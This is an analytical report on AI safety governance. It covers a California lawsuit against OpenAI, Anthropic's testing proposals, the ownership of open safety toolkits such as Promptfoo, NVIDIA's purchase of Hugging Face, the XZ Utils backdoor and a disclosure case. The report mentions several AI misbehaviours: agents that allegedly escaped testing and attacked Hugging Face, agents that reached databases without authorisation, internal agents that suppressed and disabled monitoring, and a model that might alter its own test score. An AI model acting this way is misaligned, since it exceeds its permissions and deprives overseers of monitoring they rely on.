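California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading the public about it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office said the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

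The suit's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public rights, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

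Bonta describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* says the others include alleged unauthorised access to code databases, informational websites and government databases with sensitive health information. The last description may be overstated if it refers to the Australian Medicare portal, which doesn't hold individual claims. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring.

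OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it published after the attack, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also says it has worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes this, and the complaint describes OpenAI's answers to his subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

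No court has tested these allegations. The claim about misleading statements is probably easier to judge. Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. A court can compare those assurances with the company's records, and under this law the state only has to prove that people were likely to be misled, not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. OpenAI's point about other labs is no defence to that claim, though it may help against the accusation that it was unusually careless.

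The nuisance claim is harder to support because Bonta has to show that OpenAI's way of testing models endangers the public at large. California counties and cities used the same theory against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but lead paint was in a great many homes. The attack on Hugging Face directly hit one company, so the 80 incidents may matter more for this claim.

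The suit could also produce evidence on questions that METR's investigation did not cover, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, subject to a judge's rulings on what is relevant or privileged. Much of this evidence may stay confidential if the two sides settle.

Using a company's own disclosures against it can discourage it from disclosing more. OpenAI's lawyers may now advise it to publish less about the next incident. Mandatory incident reports reduce this problem, because the company has to file them whether or not they help a future plaintiff.

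### Anthropic's proposals for open models

A suit like California's needs a defendant that can be located and has internal records. If volunteers around the world had run the attacking agents on downloaded weights, Bonta might have had nobody to sue. This is one reason to test powerful open-weight models before release, while a responsible developer still controls them.

In July 2026 Anthropic proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for smaller developers. It also asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for action against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Mishcon de Reya explains that Anthropic didn't call for a ban on open-weight models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

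Critics suspect Anthropic of using national security to burden its competitors, since a large company can absorb the cost of compulsory tests far more easily than a small open-source team can. Mishcon de Reya thinks the exemption for small developers does address this concern, but says AI labs shouldn't set the thresholds alone. A low threshold could stop useful releases, while a high one might exempt the models that matter. The firm is more critical about distillation, because AI companies have themselves been sued for training on allegedly pirated books.

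Another objection is that closed models can be dangerous too, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. This is a reason not to treat closed weights as a safeguard in themselves, but it isn't an argument against Anthropic's testing rule, which would also cover closed models. The firm adds that determined states will get advanced capabilities anyway, so keeping weights closed may only delay them. The delay could still be valuable if defenders used it to fix their software.

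Mandatory testing seems the best supported of the three proposals. It depends on what a model can do, not on how the developer releases it, and Mishcon de Reya thinks this also makes it easier to justify in law. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else choose the tests and publish the threshold. If the threshold were classified, like the one in the federal framework, small developers couldn't tell whether their models needed testing.

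## Running a safety project with both a public community and private clients

If a law requires testing, small developers will probably rely on free software that somebody else maintains. The maintainers can change the software's priorities, charge for parts of it or sell it. Many also sell private support to companies or governments, which pays salaries but gives those clients more influence than other users.

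### Legal home, money and priorities

A project needs a legal entity to employ people, sign contracts and own the name. An open licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0 lets everyone keep and change the code they have, but it doesn't determine who controls the official repository or the next release.

The AI Alliance consists of a charity, which handles research and shared tools, and a trade association, which handles lobbying and industry standards. A project can hand its governance to one of these bodies, or stay under a member company and get help with work such as red teaming and documentation. Either way, it has to disclose who leads it, how it makes decisions and where its code, data and money come from. If a member company breaks these rules, the Alliance reserves the right to "rally the community and its resources to provide a remedy". That wording is vague, and the rules include no explicit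 power to take the repository away from the company.

The Alliance also says that nobody should bring confidential information into any of its projects. This is awkward for a toolkit with private clients, since a client's report of an unfixed flaw is usually confidential. One solution is for a charity to own the code and the name while a separate company sells support. Their agreement then has to require the company to tell the charity about every flaw it learns of in the shared code.

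The table compares five real arrangements.

| Project | Money | Who decides | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect (government) | British taxpayers | The UK AI Security Institute | Frequent releases without needing customers | The institute's remit changes with government policy |
| ROOST (non-profit) | Foundations and technology companies | Its own board and staff | Turns companies' in-house safety tools into shared ones | Some donors run the products that its tools are meant to make safer |
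| MLCommons (industry consortium) | Mainly member organisations | A board and working groups | Gives competing models the same hidden test | Some members sell the models it grades |
| NeMo Guardrails (company, with a paid version) | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Free code, with professional support for those who pay | NVIDIA decides what only paying customers get |
| Promptfoo (start-up, bought by a developer) | Investors, then OpenAI | OpenAI | Tests models from many companies | Its owner makes some of those models |

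Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) started in February 2025 with more than $27 million in pledges. Its first backers included Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. It publishes free software for tasks such as finding child abuse material and reviewing reported posts. One of its tools, Osprey, began as Discord's own system for catching abuse. NeMo Guardrails applies rules to a chatbot, such as keeping it off certain topics. Anthropic had a milder form of Promptfoo's conflict of interest when it released Petri, because people use Petri to test models that include Anthropic's own Claude.

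Whoever pays for a toolkit has a lot of influence over what it tests by default. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses the machine learning library PyTorch to show how a platform's owner can shape an entire field's usual methods and benchmarks. Public money doesn't remove this influence. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Anyone can still write a bias test for Inspect, but they may have to maintain it without the institute's help.

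A private client such as a bank may want compliance reports, while volunteers may want tests in more languages. The maintainers can't satisfy everyone, but they can publish their plans and mark the items that a client paid for. They can also limit how much of their income comes from any one client, so that they can afford to refuse a request.

What these projects charge for also matters. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*, a note for investors, points out that NVIDIA's scanner garak already provides basic attack tests for free, so Promptfoo has to make its money from team features, dashboards and continuous monitoring. This is a good division for any safety toolkit, because reserving tests or security fixes for paying clients would leave everyone else less safe.

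### What is public, and who hears of a flaw first

A project like this should publish its code, releases, funding sources and decisions unless it has a specific reason not to. Clients' data and test logs belong to the clients and can stay private. Unfixed flaws can stay private too, but only for a limited time, because they affect people who never agreed to the secrecy.

Clients will sometimes ask for early warning of flaws as part of their support contract, but the maintainers should be reluctant to sell it. Computer security has a precedent for early warning that doesn't depend on payment. Organisations that distribute Linux share a private mailing list for unfixed flaws so they can prepare updates for their users. The list allows at most 14 days of secrecy. By the same reasoning, the maintainers of a safety toolkit could give early notice to a company that hosts it for thousands of people,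 whether or not that company is a client.

### Promptfoo under OpenAI

Promptfoo, which attacks AI applications with test prompts and grades the results, shows how quickly a toolkit's ownership can change. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded the company in 2024. Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo* reports that it raised $23.6 million from investors. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was buying the company and would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents (OpenAI, 2026).

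At that point Promptfoo had 23 staff and about 130,000 active developers a month. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promised that it would remain open source and keep supporting a diverse range of providers and models. So far OpenAI seems to have kept the first promise. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) found in November that the project still had its MIT licence and had published a release on 25 October. The free edition allowed 10,000 test attacks a month, enough to run 200 prompts 50 times each. OpenAI also has a business reason to maintain Promptfoo, since it now publishes a guide for customers moving to Promptfoo from OpenAI's own testing product.

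TinyFish, a company newsletter, is more sceptical. It says that Promptfoo's default grader for attack tests runs on GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI has announced no barrier between the open project and its commercial product. The grader is the lesser problem, because testers can choose a different one and compare the results. Rigging the scoring would also be risky for OpenAI, because anyone can read the code.

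A missing test is harder to notice than a suspicious line of code. If OpenAI's staff put off adding an attack that works unusually well on OpenAI's models, outsiders might assume they were just busy. People who use Promptfoo to test OpenAI's models should therefore also run a second tool, and check whether attacks that outsiders contribute get into the official version.

The licence allows dissatisfied users to fork the project, but a fork would need enough of the existing contributors to join and someone to pay for the work that the 23 employees did. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports more than 248 contributors. OpenAI could reduce the need for a fork by letting a few outside contributors approve changes to the open version, including new attacks.

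### NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face

The same ownership question arises on a larger scale at Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that it had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Fortune (2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, so NVIDIA is paying mostly for the platform's position among developers.

NVIDIA wouldn't be a neutral owner. It sells the chips that most AI models run on, and says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. It also has stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026) reports that AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, which make competing chips, had invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had turned down a $500 million investment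 from NVIDIA the year before. He had said that "concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI", according to HotHardware's *It's Official*. DW reports that he now tells interviewers he will run an independent, neutral platform inside NVIDIA.

NVIDIA made four promises:

1. Hugging Face will remain an open platform for the whole AI ecosystem.
2. People can go on uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose.
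3. The platform will go on supporting other companies' chips.
4. Nobody will need NVIDIA's computing power to build on Hugging Face or deploy models through it.

*NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), published by Inside the Suits, a small site that tracks executives' promises, attributes the first three promises to NVIDIA's filing with the American securities regulator and the fourth to a post by Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive. The distinction became important when Huang resigned on 11 November, but the fourth promise doesn't rest on his word alone, because NVIDIA also published it in the announcement on its corporate blog.

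A platform could keep all four promises and still show NVIDIA's models first in search results or make them easier to run than others. NVIDIA did not state in its announcement how long the promises will last.

Few people could enforce them. NVIDIA's shareholders can sue over a filing that misled them, but they would have a weak claim if the company sincerely announced a plan and later dropped it. Favouring NVIDIA's chips might even make the shareholders money. Users depend on Hugging Face's terms of service, but platforms generally reserve the right to change their terms. Users can move their models elsewhere, but Hugging Face is valuable because it hosts more than three million models in one place.

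Competition authorities have more power. The US Justice Department has asked whether the Hugging Face deal would let NVIDIA capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to two unnamed people quoted in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The department has also looked at NVIDIA's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for running supercomputers. The inquiries may come to nothing, but if the department objected to the Hugging Face deal, it could go to court, and a settlement could turn NVIDIA's voluntary promises into a court order.

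A regulator can enforce a binding condition, but not a promise in a blog post. China approved NVIDIA's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on condition that NVIDIA kept supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. In September 2025, the Chinese regulator said a preliminary investigation had found violations, though politics may have influenced the timing.

As of early December, NVIDIA still expected to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Inside the Suits proposes a sensible test of whether people can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms a year after the deal closes. Outsiders could improve the test by recording search rankings, download speeds and hosting options now, so that they have a baseline for comparison.

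### Whether a community can keep up the work

All these arrangements involve paid staff. Some supporters of open AI think communities should lead much more of the safety work themselves. Their most detailed case comes from the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 people in San Francisco in November 2024, which Mozilla and Columbia University paid for. François and colleagues, who wrote up the results, give three main reasons why openness helps:

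- Independent researchers can examine models and tools without asking the developer.
- People who deploy a model can fix problems themselves, and they know best how their users behave.
- Communities with different languages and cultures can define harms that a few large companies would overlook.

They also draw on computer security, where specialists generally think publishing tools for finding flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The analogy is reasonable for test software but weaker for model weights, since developers can't fix downloaded copies.

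The group acknowledged that communities still had too few tests for images, sound and languages other than English, weak defences against malicious instructions to agents, and too few ways for the people most affected by AI to take part. Tools often duplicated each other or didn't work together. The participants came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and Hugging Face as well as from universities and non-profits, and their meeting was part of a series that began with an open letter supporting openness. So the paper is a well-informed case by supporters, and it doesn't measure whether community-led projects find more flaws or fix them sooner.

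In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) also support open AI but doubt that communities can sustain it. They write that red teaming and monitoring require "sustained investment that volunteer communities and underfunded organizations cannot reliably provide". They add that developers make some of the most important safety decisions when choosing training data, before any volunteer sees the weights.

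Their other objection is that closed companies benefit from the volunteers' labour. A company can use a community's tests and datasets to improve a closed model and give nothing back. It can also collect work directly through coding agents such as Claude Code. Open-source programmers increasingly use these agents, whose subscriptions cost much less than using the same models through independent open tools. The programmers' prompts, corrections and decisions about which code to accept can become valuable training data for the company.

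The first objection applies more strongly to models than to toolkits, because training a leading model takes thousands of processors, while a toolkit mainly needs people. Promptfoo reached a very large public with 23 people. But few projects can pay that many, and occasional volunteers are better at contributing a new test than at answering every security report for ten years.

The second objection depends on what the company gives in return. If OpenAI uses a community's test to find and fix a dangerous flaw in ChatGPT, the company gains, but so do its users. The volunteers have a fair complaint if the company keeps its improvements to the test private and pays nothing towards maintenance, which MIT and Apache licences allow.

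Tan and colleagues want governments and other public institutions to pay for the shared infrastructure. Tan belongs to the Public AI Network, which promotes this approach, but the approach has worked at least on a modest scale. Smith and colleagues report that the French government has funded the core developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. Inspect, a safety toolkit, is also publicly funded. Several public funders would be better than one, because a single government can easily change its priorities.

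### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils, a small program for compressing files, shows what can happen when a project has too few maintainers. Most versions of Linux include it, yet for years it depended largely on one man, Lasse Collin. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful contributions in 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to let someone else help. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the program was an unpaid hobby. He gradually gave Jia Tan the authority to publish new versions.

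On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through the software that administrators use to log in remotely. Part of the attack was in the downloadable release files but not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed that part.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor 34 days later because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. The compromised version had reached some test editions of Linux but few everyday systems. Openness helped because Freund could trace the delay through the source code and warn everyone at once. But nobody had noticed the backdoor while reviewing the code, and luck had a lot to do with his discovery.

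An attacker could do the same to a safety toolkit. Companies often run such tools on machines with access to unreleased models, and a hidden change could steal credentials or alter a score. Requiring a second person to approve each release would have made the XZ attack harder, and so would building the release files automatically from the public code. Both measures need at least two active, vetted maintainers, so paying a second maintainer may be the most useful way to spend a client's money on the public version.

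### A client asks for 90 days of silence

In this invented case, five people maintain a toolkit with 5,000 public users and several private clients. One client, a bank, provides $400,000 of the project's $1 million annual budget. The bank reports that a specially written answer from a model can make the toolkit's report viewer run code on the tester's computer. It asks the maintainers to say nothing for 90 days, because its approval process for new software takes that long. The maintainers expect to have a fix in 14 days.

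Suppose the number of users who haven't installed a fix halves every week after it comes out. Together, the 5,000 users then spend about 50,000 days exposed after the release, plus 5,000 for each day before it.

| Option | Total exposure | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Up to 120,000 user-days | Attackers have the details for two weeks before there is a fix |
| Withhold the fix and the news for 90 days | About 500,000 user-days | Public users carry the risk for the bank's convenience |
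| Release the fix on day 14 without explaining it | More than 120,000 user-days | Attackers can study the changed code, while users see no reason to hurry |
| Release the fix with a warning on day 14 and the details later | About 120,000 user-days | The bank may still be running the old version |

Exposure is more dangerous after a release, because attackers become more active once they know about a flaw. The bank could cite this as a reason to wait, but public users go through this period whether the release comes on day 14 or day 90. Waiting until day 90 adds 76 days of exposure beforehand and mainly helps the bank.

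The usual 90-day deadline in computer security doesn't support the bank's request either. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, gives the maker up to 90 days to produce a fix. If the fix is ready in time, the team normally publishes the details 30 days after the fix is released. The deadline limits how long a fix may take, and the maintainers need only 14 days.

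I would choose the last option, on this timetable:

| Day | What the maintainers do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Confirm receipt, reproduce the flaw and restrict the details to the people working on it |
| 2 | Tell the bank the planned release date and how to switch off the viewer until then |
| 10 | Finish the fix, including one for the older version that the bank uses |
| 12 | Announce that an urgent update is coming, without revealing where the flaw is |
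| 14 | Release the fix to everyone at the same hour, with a warning |
| 30 | If the fix is late, publish the warning and the workaround anyway |
| 44 | Publish the technical details |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the maintainers should publish the workaround the same day. If they supply the toolkit commercially in the European Union, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules, which took effect in September 2026, may also require them to notify the authorities within 24 hours.

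The warning on day 14 should give the affected versions, the severity, the workaround and the signs of an attack. It should also list which past results need rechecking, since a model that could run code on the tester's computer might have changed its own score. On day 44 the maintainers can explain the cause, add a test that would catch the flaw if it came back, and give the dates they received the report and acted on it. They should mention that a client asked for a longer delay, but needn't name the bank.

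The bank may cancel its contract, and two of the five maintainers could lose their jobs. The project would do better to settle this before taking the bank's money, with a clause stating that flaws in the public code aren't the client's confidential information and that the project will release fixes to everyone at once. The bank could still pay for a faster reply, a fix for its older version and help with its approval process.
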